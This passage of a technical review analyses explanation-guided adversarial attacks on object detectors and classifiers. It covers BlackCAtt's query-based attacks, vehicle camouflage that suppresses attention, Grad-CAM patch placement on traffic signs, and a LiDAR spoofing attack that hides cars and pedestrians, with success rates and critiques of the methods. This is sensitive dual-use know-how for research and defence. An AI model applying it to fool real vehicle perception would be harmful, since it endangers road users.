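where $y^t$ is the detector's confidence in the target class. The first factor is the same averaged gradient that Grad-CAM uses, with negative values removed, and it picks out the feature maps that support "dog". The second picks out the locations where those maps are active. TFA then minimises

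$$L = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_i \left\lVert w_i \odot (v^{\text{adv}}_i - v^g_i) \right\rVert^2$$

where $v^{\text{adv}}_i$ holds the altered image's features. The weight is zero wherever the guide's feature is inactive, so the loss never asks the attack to erase features there. This suits an attack that only has to add an object. FIA also weights features by their gradients, but it takes the weights from the victim image and suppresses the features that support the true class.

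Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested TFA on 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. They attacked each image once for every target class, running 80 steps and letting each pixel value change by up to 16. For comparison, they altered TOG and CAA to create false objects instead of relabelling existing ones. The table gives average success rates.

| Dataset and detector | TOG, altered | CAA, altered | TFA |
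|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 17.2% | 21.6% | 42.1% |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 0.2% | 26.9% | 99.8% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 60.9% | 69.4% | 90.5% |
| BDD100K, YOLOv5 | 0.2% | 24.4% | 98.3% |

TOG's near-total failure on YOLOv5 suggests that the altered version was a weak baseline. Zhang, Sun and colleagues think its objectness and class terms conflicted. TFA doesn't try to relabel existing objects, so the comparison also doesn't measure how well it would do that.

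Their ablation on COCO is more useful for judging the attention weights. They lowered the cap to 8 for YOLOv5, where the attack would otherwise succeed almost every time.

| Weights used | Faster R-CNN, cap 16 | YOLOv5, cap 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Class attention only | 32.0% | 94.8% |
| Spatial attention only | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Both | 42.1% | 96.1% |

Even without attention weights, the attack beat both altered baselines on each detector. Most of TFA's advantage on YOLOv5 therefore comes from imitating the guide's features. On Faster R-CNN, the weights helped substantially, and combining them with feature imitation added more than the sum of their separate gains. The success rate for motorcycles rose from 15.2% to 48.7%. The class weights are a form of attribution in the usual sense, so TFA is more clearly an explanation-guided attack than the relabelling attack of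 Sun, Cheng and colleagues.

Since TFA doesn't depend on the objects in the victim image, one perturbation can work on many images. A single perturbation per class, built on the COCO images, made YOLOv5 detect a nonexistent object of the chosen class in 78.8% of attempts on 200 new images, and Faster R-CNN in 42.6%. A relabelling perturbation is harder to reuse because the objects differ in position, size and appearance between images.

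### Related work in 2026

Recent defence research also involves relabelling and object-specific perturbations. *ODPure* (2026) defends against backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model so that a trigger in the image later causes an error. The errors it covers include a wrong label with an accurate box. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds perturbations confined to one object's box, using the set of predictions that match that object. The defender must therefore decide which predictions belong to an object, as the attacker must.

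The closest successor to the task-specific score is in *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which cites Sun, Cheng and colleagues' candidate selection but attacks vision-language models that interpret aerial images. The attacker uses surrogate image encoders to build a perturbation meant to make the model describe one image as if it were another. Fu, Bai and colleagues argue that attention scores mainly show which patches matter to the model's current interpretation of the image, not which ones respond when the attacker pushes towards the target. They therefore combine attention scores with gradients of the similarity between the altered image and the target image. Their score depends on the attacker's goal, as the score for candidate boxes does, but it ranks image patches and so is much closer to an attribution map.

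## Can an attacker who sees only a detector's outputs use explanations?

The attacks on detectors described so far rely on gradients, either the target's own or a surrogate's. An attacker with only query access can build an explanation without gradients by masking parts of the image and recording whether the detector still finds the object. BlackCAtt, introduced by Navaratnarajah and colleagues in December 2025, uses such explanations to choose which areas of an image to perturb. This makes the perturbations much harder to see, but restricting an existing attack to those areas usually lowers its success rate. Building the explanation also takes about 2,000 queries per image.

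### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explained image classifiers by showing them randomly masked copies of a picture. A pixel scores highly if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. With a detector there is no fixed output to record, because the boxes shift as the mask changes. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted the method to detectors and called the result D-RISE. It compares the detection to be explained, $d_t$, with each box $d_j$ that the detector produces on a masked copy:

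$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert \, \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j$$

Here $L$ is the position of a box, $P$ its list of class probabilities and $O$ its objectness score. Because the three factors are multiplied, one low factor lowers the whole score. A box with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 scores only 0.36. D-RISE weights each mask by the highest score among the boxes on that masked copy, then adds the weighted masks to get the map.

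Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues usually used 5,000 masks per image. They built each mask from a 16 by 16 grid, where each cell had a 50% chance of being visible. The same masked copies work for every object in the image. On a graphics card of the time, an image took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN.

The full score uses class probabilities and raw predictions, which a service may not return. An attacker who sees only final boxes and labels can treat each label as certain. The score is then the highest IoU with any returned box that has the right label.

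### Responsibility and minimal sufficient pixel sets

ReX, a tool originally built for classifiers, searches for important pixels more systematically than random masking does. It also returns a set of pixels as well as a ranking. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a minimal sufficient pixel set. The set is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when every other pixel is masked, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Finding such a set exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates it:

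1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and query the model on combinations of them, with the rest masked.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient combination that includes it. A rectangle that belongs to no such combination gets zero.
3. Divide the responsible rectangles again and repeat, down to pieces of fewer than ten pixels. If the model needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
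4. Start again from other random divisions, average the results and rank the pixels.
5. Reveal pixels in order of rank until the model gives its original answer.

On real photographs, the sufficient sets covered 3 to 5% of the image on average. A sufficient set has to preserve the model's answer but not its confidence, and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) warns that this confidence can be very low.

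### An example with four cells

Suppose a photograph of a sink is divided into four cells. The top two show the tap and a bare patch of wall, and the bottom two show the basin and the drain. The detector's box covers only the bottom two. The detector reports a sink whenever the basin and at least one of the tap and the drain are visible.

There are 16 ways to mask the four cells, and the detection survives in six of them. If the box never moves and every surviving detection scores 1, the two methods give these results:

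| Cell | Inside the box | D-RISE total over all 16 masks | ReX responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin | Yes | 6 | 1/2 |
| Drain | Yes | 4 | 1/2 |
| Tap | No | 4 | 1/2 |
| Wall | No | 3 | 0 |

The wall's D-RISE total of 3 is no evidence that the wall matters, since any irrelevant cell is visible in half of the six surviving copies. ReX gives the wall zero. However, D-RISE ranks the basin above the tap and the drain, while ReX gives all three the same responsibility.

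The basin with the drain and the basin with the tap are both minimal sufficient sets, and the second is half outside the box. Which one ReX returns depends on how it breaks the tie. If it revealed the tap, then the drain, then the basin, it would return all three cells, which are sufficient but not minimal.

To remove a detection, an attacker needs a necessary set, meaning pixels whose loss changes the answer. A sufficient set shows only what is enough to keep the detection. In the sink example, covering the tap would not remove the detection, because the drain can take its place. Covering the basin would, as would covering the tap and drain together, so each of these is a necessary set. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set, provided that revealing more of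 the image never undoes the classification. A sufficient set is therefore a reasonable place to start looking, though changing part of it may have no effect.

### Pixels outside the box

Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Explain Once*, adapted ReX to detectors by explaining all the objects in an image together. With ten objects, their tool needed 271 queries on YOLO, compared with 2,071 for the original method. They called it a "non-controversial assumption" that a good explanation lies inside the object's box. Their tool reveals only pixels from inside that box, so it could not have returned the tap in the example.

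D-RISE had already cast doubt on this assumption. Its maps highlighted ski poles as evidence for skis, and taps as evidence for sinks, even though the taps were outside the boxes. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 detector on images with a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot away from the hydrant, the detector could report a hydrant where there was only background. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) measured how much ordinary backgrounds help. Both Faster R-CNN and YOLO did best with 100 pixels of background on each side of the object, and did worse with more.

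Navaratnarajah and colleagues computed sufficient sets for detections in COCO images, using a version of ReX that considers the detection's box but can also go outside it. About 62% of the 5,437 sets for YOLO were at least partly outside the box, as were 63% of the 2,717 sets for RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector. The figure for Faster R-CNN is about 74%, but the percentages used to calculate it add up to more than 100.

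These figures make detectors look more dependent on context than they are, because a single stray pixel puts a set in the "not fully inside" group. Averaged over all levels of confidence, about 86% of the pixels in YOLO's sets were inside the box, and about 81% of those in RT-DETR's. Some of the pixels outside may belong to the edge of an object whose box is slightly too small. But this can't explain all of the results, since nearly 7% of RT-DETR's sets did not overlap the box at all.

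Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the part of the set that lies outside the box. They blurred those pixels, added noise to them, shifted them or replaced their values. On YOLO this removed the detection in 254 to 358 cases, depending on the type of change. The same changes to the part inside the box removed it in 297 to 1,241 cases. In one image, shifting pixels outside the box turned a car, detected with a confidence of 0.54, into a bench. On the other two detectors, each type of change outside the box removed the detection in only 5 to 11 cases.

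Changing pixels outside the bounding box made YOLO report a new object almost as often as changing pixels inside it (658 to 686 cases, compared with 683 to 744). The test didn't compare these changes with changes to background pixels that ReX rated as unimportant, so it doesn't show that an attacker has to find the causal pixels.

Other studies suggest that the background matters well beyond the edge of an object. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) designed visible patches that overlapped no object of interest but stopped YOLO from detecting a whole category. Training with less context reduced this weakness. *ContextShift* (2026) varied how well objects matched their backgrounds and found that missed detections mostly reflected fewer candidate boxes rather than candidates with low confidence. An unsuitable background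 can apparently stop the raw predictions from forming, leaving nothing for non-maximum suppression to filter.

### BlackCAtt with boxes and labels only

BlackCAtt can aim to remove a detection, change its label or add a false one. It has two basic algorithms, both of which need only the boxes and labels that the detector returns:

- The blended algorithm ranks pixels by responsibility and adds noise to the top-ranked ones, trying shares from 1% of the image up to all of it.
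- The other algorithm, MoG (presumably for "mixture of Gaussians"), concentrates the noise around 3 to 15 peaks.

When an attack works, BlackCAtt repeats it with weaker noise, down to a twentieth of the original strength, and keeps the version that distorts the image least.

The main tests used three detectors (YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR) and COCO images with a single detection. The next table gives success rates on YOLO when the distortion had to stay below 0.05 on LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people by comparing a neural network's internal features for each.

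| Method | Remove | Change label | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected noise | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Targeted noise | 10.0% | 4.4% | 23.1% |
| BlackCAtt, blended | 28.4% | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| BlackCAtt, MoG with ReX map | 31.2% | 18.6% | 47.5% |
| BlackCAtt, MoG with D-RISE map | 32.7% | 21.8% | 53.3% |

BlackCAtt did two to five times as well as targeted noise. D-RISE doesn't produce sufficient sets, so for the last row Navaratnarajah and colleagues took the D-RISE map and applied ReX's final step, which reveals pixels in order of rank. This worked slightly better than ReX's own ranking, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on how ReX assigns responsibility. Noise is a weak baseline, though, and an attacker who can also see confidence scores has much better options.

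### BlackCAtt as a wrapper for other attacks

If an attacker can see scores, BlackCAtt can wrap an existing query attack. It finds the sufficient set, then lets the attack change only the pixels in that set. Navaratnarajah and colleagues wrapped Square Attack, Sparse-RS and the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA), which was designed for detectors. Sparse-RS could change at most 0.5% of the pixels. Square Attack and PRFA had an L2 budget of 4/255, which appears to be a per-pixel average. The table gives success rates on YOLO.

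| Goal | Square Attack | Wrapped | PRFA | Wrapped | Sparse-RS | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 27.7% | 24.0% | 17.7% | 11.2% | 76.9% | 64.1% |
| Change label | 5.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Add | 79.2% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 73.7% |

The wrapper lowered the success rate in seven of the nine comparisons. On RT-DETR, it reduced removals from 8.1% to 4.7% with Square Attack and from 18.0% to 17.1% with Sparse-RS. Some drop in success is expected, as with the masked gradient attacks on classifiers.

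In return, the attacker changes far less of the image. In Navaratnarajah and colleagues' main example, Square Attack, the share of changed pixels fell from 98.7% to 7.2%. But under an L2 budget, an attack that changes fewer pixels can change each one more. When Square Attack added false detections, the wrapper cut the share of changed pixels from 98.9% to 5.1%, while the L2 size fell only from 0.0153 to 0.0133. By a rough calculation from these averages, each changed value moved by about 15 out of 255 instead of 4. The result was still less noticeable as measured by LPIPS, which fell from 0.029 to 0.011.

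PRFA benefited most on the same task. The wrapped version changed 4.5% of the pixels, each by about as much as before, and LPIPS fell from 0.083 to 0.002 without lowering the success rate. Sparse-RS changes a fixed number of pixels, so the wrapper can only change their locations. When the goal was removal, this reduced LPIPS from 0.241 to 0.065 but lowered the success rate by almost 13 percentage points.

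### The cost of the map

Finding the sufficient set takes about 2,125 queries per image. An attacker must make these queries before the attack starts, unless the service itself returns suitable explanations. By comparison, plain Square Attack needed only 274 queries on average to remove a detection.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that the attacker can reuse one map for every goal, and that most wrapped attacks then need fewer queries. For instance, Square Attack needed 107 queries to add a false detection without the wrapper and 23 with it. At that rate, the attacker would have to attack the same image about 25 times to save as many queries as it takes to make the map. Attacking the image once for each of the three goals would save only about 1,090 queries, roughly half the number needed for the map, even if wrapped removals took none.

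The reduction in queries may also be smaller than it looks, because the averages seem to leave out failed attacks. Each attack could run for up to 3,500 iterations, and plain Square Attack failed to remove the detection in 72% of cases, so an average that included failures should be above 2,500. If failures are left out, a wrapped attack that succeeds only on the easiest images will appear faster. When Square Attack was used to change labels, the wrapper cut the average from 840 queries to 110 but also cut the success rate from 5.4% to 1.3%.

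A map that needs fewer queries might change this calculation. The 2023 version of ReX explained ten objects with 271 queries, though it would miss any useful pixels outside the boxes.

### Several sufficient sets and other limits

BlackCAtt attacks one sufficient set, but an image may contain several. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched for sets that don't overlap in 3,923 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 classifier. They found more than one in 92% of the photographs, and three or four in about half. Even when each set had to keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence, 48% of the photographs had more than one. In a picture of a tennis player, part of the racket was enough for the classifier to answer "racket", and so was part of the player's shorts. An attacker who disrupted only the racket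 might leave the answer unchanged.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the same redundancy in detectors could explain some of their failed attacks. They could not test this because they knew of no tool that finds several sufficient sets for a detection. They also acknowledge that BlackCAtt works poorly when the map is noisy, and that testing only on COCO does not show that the results hold for other kinds of image.

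Images with several detections were much harder to attack. Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe the results of a small experiment on such images as similar to the main ones, but Square Attack's removal rate on YOLO was only 4.4%, or 4.2% with the wrapper. A version of MoG that uses confidence scores removed detections in 16.0% of cases, compared with 13.0% for Sparse-RS under the same limit on changed pixels. Its successful attacks took half as many queries as those of Sparse-RS, not counting the queries used to make the map. On images with one detection, the same version succeeded much less often than Sparse-RS (58.2% against 76.9%).

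## Do explanation-guided attacks work on physical objects and LiDAR?

Some explanation-guided attacks have worked on physical objects on a small scale. Printed camouflage that suppresses a model's attention has hidden a toy car from several detectors, though camouflage designed without an attention map hid it more often. Attribution maps also helped a 2026 attack on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, but the researchers tested that attack only on recorded data.

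### What a physical attack has to survive

BlackCAtt and most of the other attacks so far edit an image file, so the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker set. An attacker who prints or paints a pattern controls only the surface of an object. The printer may be unable to reproduce a colour, the lighting changes it further, and the camera adds noise. Distance shrinks the pattern to fewer pixels, and the viewing angle distorts it or hides part of it. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that physical attacks therefore usually need larger perturbations than digital ones.

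Nguyen and colleagues describe three common ways to prepare a perturbation for these conditions. The first, expectation over transformation, minimises the average of the attacker's loss over many simulated changes $t$ in lighting, angle and so on:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(t(x + \delta)\big)$$

The second is a non-printability score, which adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour the printer can produce. The third is a smoothness loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels because a camera may not capture fine noise. If the loss squares the differences, it is 0.98 for a row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.02 for a row with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2.

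Many researchers use simulators because testing in the real world is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one study of simulated stickers on road signs did not check how closely its images matched real ones.

### Suppressing attention on a vehicle

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) introduced DAS, a method for generating vehicle camouflage from a model's attention map. Like the Attack on Attention, it assumes that different models attend to similar parts of an object. The attacker starts with a 3D model of a car, renders it in scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and adjusts the car's texture to minimise a loss with three terms:

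$$L = L_{\text{model}} + \lambda L_{\text{human}} + L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term breaks up the "heated" regions of the attention map, which the method finds by recursive search, to move the model's attention off the car. The second keeps the texture close to a chosen seed picture so that the camouflage looks less suspicious to people. The third is the smoothness loss.

The original tests used CARLA images and 144 photographs of a toy car with printed camouflage; testing on a real vehicle was left to future work. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*FCA*, 2021) repeated the toy-car test with their own full-coverage camouflage attack. Because DAS paints only the roof, bonnet and doors, they also made "DAS-full", which covers the whole body. The table gives the share of images in which each detector still found the car.

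| Setting | Camouflage | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | 92.1% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 89.2% |
| Simulation | DAS | 72.6% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| Simulation | DAS-full | 60.5% | 51.4% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| Simulation | FCA | 32.1% | 34.0% | 28.7% | 30.8% |
| Toy car | None | 100% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 96.5% |
| Toy car | DAS | 100% | 65.3% | 52.1% | 68.1% |
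| Toy car | DAS-full | 94.4% | 43.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Toy car | FCA | 65.3% | 24.3% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

When printed, DAS still affected three of the four detectors but not YOLOv5. Covering the whole car helped in every case, because a camera at any angle then sees some of the pattern. FCA covers the same area as DAS-full and did better on every detector, by 15 to 29 percentage points. The two attacks differ mainly in their losses, which suggests that suppressing attention works less well than attacking the detector's outputs. However, Wang and colleagues made the DAS-full camouflage themselves and may have tuned FCA, their own attack, more carefully.

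Later work changed how the attack uses the map. *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* reports that searching for heated regions is inefficient on some high-resolution maps. Its attack instead minimises the following loss for the part of the map on the car:

$$L_{\text{car}} = \alpha_1 \bar{S} + \alpha_2 \frac{\bar{S}_k}{\bar{S}}$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the average attention and $\bar{S}_k$ is the average of the $k$ highest values. The second part is needed because a low average can hide a hot spot. Attention values of (2, 2, 2, 2) and (8, 0, 0, 0) have the same average, but with $k = 1$ the ratio is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. For the background, the attack uses the same expression with the sign reversed, so it creates hot spots there. Its training and test images came from CARLA, with the camera looking steeply down at the car.

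*Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (2024), a follow-up to DAS, includes physical tests, but only on classifiers. *Transferable Adversarial Camouflage Attacks with Multi-layer Topology Tuning for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) attacks detectors. It links the attended regions of several layers into a graph and uses the graph to spread the perturbation across them. In physical tests, the attack succeeded 56.3% of the time on Faster R-CNN, 48.5% on Mask R-CNN and 93.4% on Deformable DETR, the highest rates among the methods compared.

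### Attention maps drawn after the attack

FCA designs its camouflage without using attention maps, so it is not an explanation-guided attack. Its loss lowers the detector's class probability, its objectness score and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and adds a smoothness term. The paper includes attention maps like those in the DAS work, but Wang and colleagues computed them with Grad-CAM only after finishing the camouflage. They used a ResNet-50 classifier for these maps, which showed attention scattered across the image, rather than any of the detectors they had attacked.

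As with RAD, such pictures are weak evidence about why an attack succeeded. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates natural damage to traffic signs and likewise uses Grad-CAM only to interpret the results. The classifier's attention stayed on the important parts of the sign but it still misclassified the sign, so an attack can evidently succeed without moving attention off the object.

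### Choosing where to stick a patch

Position matters more for a patch, such as those in the targeted attacks on aerial images, than for a full-body camouflage. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) choose the position with Grad-CAM. They compute the map for the target class on a surrogate ResNet-50 and centre the patch on the map's highest point. A generator network then produces the patch from a seed image, using a loss that rewards the target class and keeps the patch similar in appearance to the seed.

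They tested this on ImageNet and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The next table gives success rates on three vision transformers trained to recognise the signs. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the two patch sizes cover about 2% and 8% of each image.

| Patch and model | Random position | Centre | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, ViT-B/16 | 1.3% | 41.5% | 89.5% |
| 32 × 32, ViT-B/32 | 11.1% | 95.1% | 97.1% |
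| 32 × 32, ViT-L/14 | 13.9% | 56.0% | 90.9% |
| 64 × 64, ViT-B/16 | 3.7% | 77.0% | 98.5% |
| 64 × 64, ViT-B/32 | 36.3% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| 64 × 64, ViT-L/14 | 13.7% | 96.3% | 97.0% |

Placing the patch at the centre is a fairer comparison than placing it at random, because the sign is usually at the centre and a random patch may miss it. Grad-CAM placement was far better than central placement in three of the six cases and only slightly better in the others. It usually did better on ImageNet too, but with a small patch on ViT-B/32 it succeeded on 33.4% of images, compared with 98.0% for central placement.

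The paper also reports inconsistent figures for how much Grad-CAM placement helps. In the main ImageNet comparison, a large patch against ViT-B/16 succeeded 79.9% of the time at the centre and almost 100% at the Grad-CAM position. In an ablation that appears to use the same model and settings, the centre reached 99.9%, so Grad-CAM placement had almost no advantage.

Kazoom and colleagues pasted all their patches digitally and named printed tests as future work. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) also works digitally, pasting ten existing patches at three sizes across a dense grid of positions on 50,000 ImageNet images. An exhaustive test like this can show whether the position an explanation map ranks highest is among the most effective.

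On a real sign, the most effective position for a patch may also be too easy to notice. Ji and colleagues observe that people soon spot patches over the digits or arrows, because drivers look at those parts. Their attack instead puts a narrow ring of camouflage around the sign's edge, which it finds with a segmentation model rather than an attribution map. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The attack fooled the classifier it was built on in 78.3% of cases and three others in 43.3% to 51.7%. Success fell as the distance grew, though the small printouts may have exaggerated the drop.

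### One map for every car

A LiDAR sensor builds a 3D point cloud by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Attackers can spoof the sensor by firing delayed pulses back at it, which makes real points disappear or move along the laser beam. Earlier attacks hid an object by disturbing a whole wedge of space, or frustum, in front of the sensor. This takes a lot of laser power and can overheat the equipment.

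You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, use attribution to aim at smaller parts of the wedge. An attacker on the road has no time to compute a map for each passing car, so they prepare one map in advance for a whole class of objects:

1. Take the points that belong to one car and move them in 25 steps along straight lines from a fixed base point to their real positions. This replaces the fade from black to the actual picture in integrated gradients.
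2. At each step, compute the gradient of the detector's best-matching prediction, and combine the results into a score for each point.
3. Rotate and scale the car's box to a standard grid of 64 by 32 cells, each about 10 centimetres wide, and add up the scores in each cell.
4. Add the grids from all the scenes together.

To attack a new car, they divide the region around it into slices that are one degree wide as seen from the sensor. They look up each slice's score in the map, then remove or shift the points in the highest-scoring slices. Shifted points stay on their original laser beams, as they would in a real spoofing attack.

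You et al. tested two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, on KITTI and nuScenes, two datasets of recorded driving scenes. They compared their attack with digital versions of two earlier attacks: HFR, which shifts points, and PRA, which removes them. An attack succeeds if the detector no longer finds the object.

| Target | Slices disturbed | Map-guided | HFR | PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at 5 to 8 m, nuScenes | 20 | 96.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
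| Pedestrians within 20 m, KITTI | 3 | 97.0% | 74.3% | 73.6% |

On KITTI cars, the improvement was about 30 percentage points. The map-guided attack needed 10 slices on nuScenes and 15 on KITTI to match the earlier attacks' results with 20. You et al. summarise these results as degradation above 95% and an improvement of 20 to 30% on large objects, but the degradation figure depends on the number of slices. On KITTI cars, the success rate was 26.5% with 10 slices, 87.7% with 20 and 99.2% with 30.

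The number of slices also has to be compared with how wide the object appears to the sensor. Someone half a metre wide spans about 2.9 degrees at 10 metres, so three slices cover nearly the whole person. Five slices hid 94.5% of cars at around 25 metres. You et al. attribute this to distant objects having fewer points, but a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind at that distance, spans only about four degrees, so the slices may also have covered most of the car.

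In one KITTI test, disturbing slices in the order of their map scores hid every car after 30 slices, while random selection needed all 50 in the region. Removing the points and shifting them worked about equally well. The high scores lie mostly along the edges of the car's box, where most of its points are, whereas the earlier attacks aimed at the centre. An attacker might therefore do as well by simply choosing the slices with the most points, but the comparison does not include this method.

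The maps also transferred between detectors. With 30 slices, a map computed on PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, more than SECOND's own map did (88.1%). You et al. assume an attacker who can't read the victim's weights, but computing integrated gradients on the victim requires them. The transfer results therefore fit that assumption better than the tests in which the map came from the detector under attack.

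You and colleagues simulated the spoofing equipment errors reported in earlier hardware studies instead of testing on a real LiDAR. Success stayed above 94% with aiming errors of up to about four degrees. They also simulated the limits that a vehicle's speed puts on spoofing, and at 50 km/h, choosing slices with the map raised success on pedestrians from 67.4% to 92.7%. However, looking up scores about 20 centimetres too far to the right lowered success on cars from 99.2% to 72.3%, so an attacker who misjudges the car's position could lose much of the benefit.

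### How much of the evidence comes from outside a computer?

Physical tests have been reported for three of the six map-guided attacks above, all camouflage. The evidence for the patches, the LiDAR attack and the separable-attention camouflage comes from edited data or simulated scenes. Even the toy-car photographs give little evidence of how camouflage would work in traffic, because they are separate still pictures of a small object at close range.

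Simulated results at longer distances also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues found that FCA's success rate fell as the camera moved away from the car, then rose to nearly 100% at the longest distance. This rate counts only cars that the detector found without camouflage. For one range of angles at a simulated distance of 15, there were 90 images, but the reported 80.85% must be 38 successes out of 47. The detector had apparently missed almost half of the cars before the attack, so the rest may have been easy to hide.

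Attacks that don't use maps have gone further in physical tests. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers attached two printed bars to a real speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from 0.76 to 4.58 metres. Four ordinary classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle with a front camera approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model on the same vehicle, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them, still detected it at both distances.

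## Is it the explanation that makes the attack work?

Explanation-guided attacks often beat their baselines, but that does not show that the explanation was responsible. Guidance usually changes several things at once, such as which part of the image the attacker perturbs, how many pixels change and how many gradients go into each step. The few studies that separate these effects suggest that choosing where to perturb helps, but that an attacker can often choose well without an explanation method.

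### Rival causes and controls

Suppose an attacker uses an attribution map to confine PGD to a fifth of a dog photograph, and this attack does better than an older one. The reason may be that the map identified the pixels the classifier relies on, that any part of the dog would have worked, or that the older attack had poor settings. A control tests one such possibility by removing the explanation and keeping everything else the same.

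| Possible cause of the gain | Control | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| A sparser perturbation, wherever it falls | Random masks of equal area | FastJSMA succeeded on 43.98% of CIFAR-10 images, random pixels on 7.55% |
| Perturbing the object instead of the background | A mask of the object, or a patch at its centre | Grad-CAM placement clearly beat central placement in three of six traffic-sign tests |
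| The gradient, which a white-box attacker already has | A mask of the pixels with the largest plain gradients | Not reported for the masked attacks |
| Averaging many gradients | The same averaging without attribution | MIG and SIM differed by at most 1.2 points |
| A weak baseline | A well-tuned attack with equal budgets and queries, counting those spent on the map | Adding BlackCAtt's map to query attacks usually lowered their success |

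Random masks are the weakest of these controls. When the object is small, a random mask falls mostly on the background, so a map that merely locates the object will beat it. DDSA's mask raised the loss more than random pixels did, but that could be because the mask located the object.

For a white-box attack, the plain-gradient mask is the strictest control because it needs no extra computation and picks the best pixels when the model is close to linear. A more elaborate map can do better only where the linear approximation fails.

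Comparisons between masked and unmasked attacks also need the same cap on how much each pixel can change, because an L2 budget allows larger changes per pixel when fewer pixels can change.

*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) compared BlackCAtt with two kinds of noise, one covering the whole image and the other filling a band around the edge of the detection's box. The band controls for perturbing pixels near the object, but not for perturbing the object itself. To isolate the explanation's effect, the paper also needed a comparison that perturbed an equal number of unimportant pixels inside the box.

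In transfer attacks, the effect of attribution is hard to separate from the effect of averaging. The Feature Importance-aware Attack of Wang and colleagues worked better with averaged weights than with unaveraged ones, but this doesn't show how much the weights help beyond the averaging. A direct test would average ordinary pixel gradients over the same masked copies of the image and compare the resulting attack with the Feature Importance-aware Attack.

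### AFOG, which learns its own map

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) concentrates its perturbation without using any explanation method. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues built it by adding a second set of variables to PGD. The altered image is

$$x' = \Pi\left(x + A \odot P\right)$$

where $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is a map that scales it pixel by pixel, and $\Pi$ keeps the result within the budget. The attack starts with $A = 1$ everywhere and random noise in $P$. At each of ten steps, the attacker computes a loss for the detector's boxes and classes, then updates both $A$ and $P$ to make the detections worse.

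Leaving the projection aside, the chain rule gives the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = P \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = A \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}$$

Suppose brightening a pixel helps the attack, with a derivative of 2. If $P$ has already brightened the pixel by 0.01, the derivative for $A$ is 0.02, so the attack amplifies the change. If $P$ has darkened it by 0.01, the derivative is −0.02, so the attack dampens the change. The map therefore shows where the current perturbation is helping the attack, which may not be where the detector's evidence was in the clean image. Yahn and colleagues observed that the map tends to start on the main objects and then spread, in one case to the sky above a boat.

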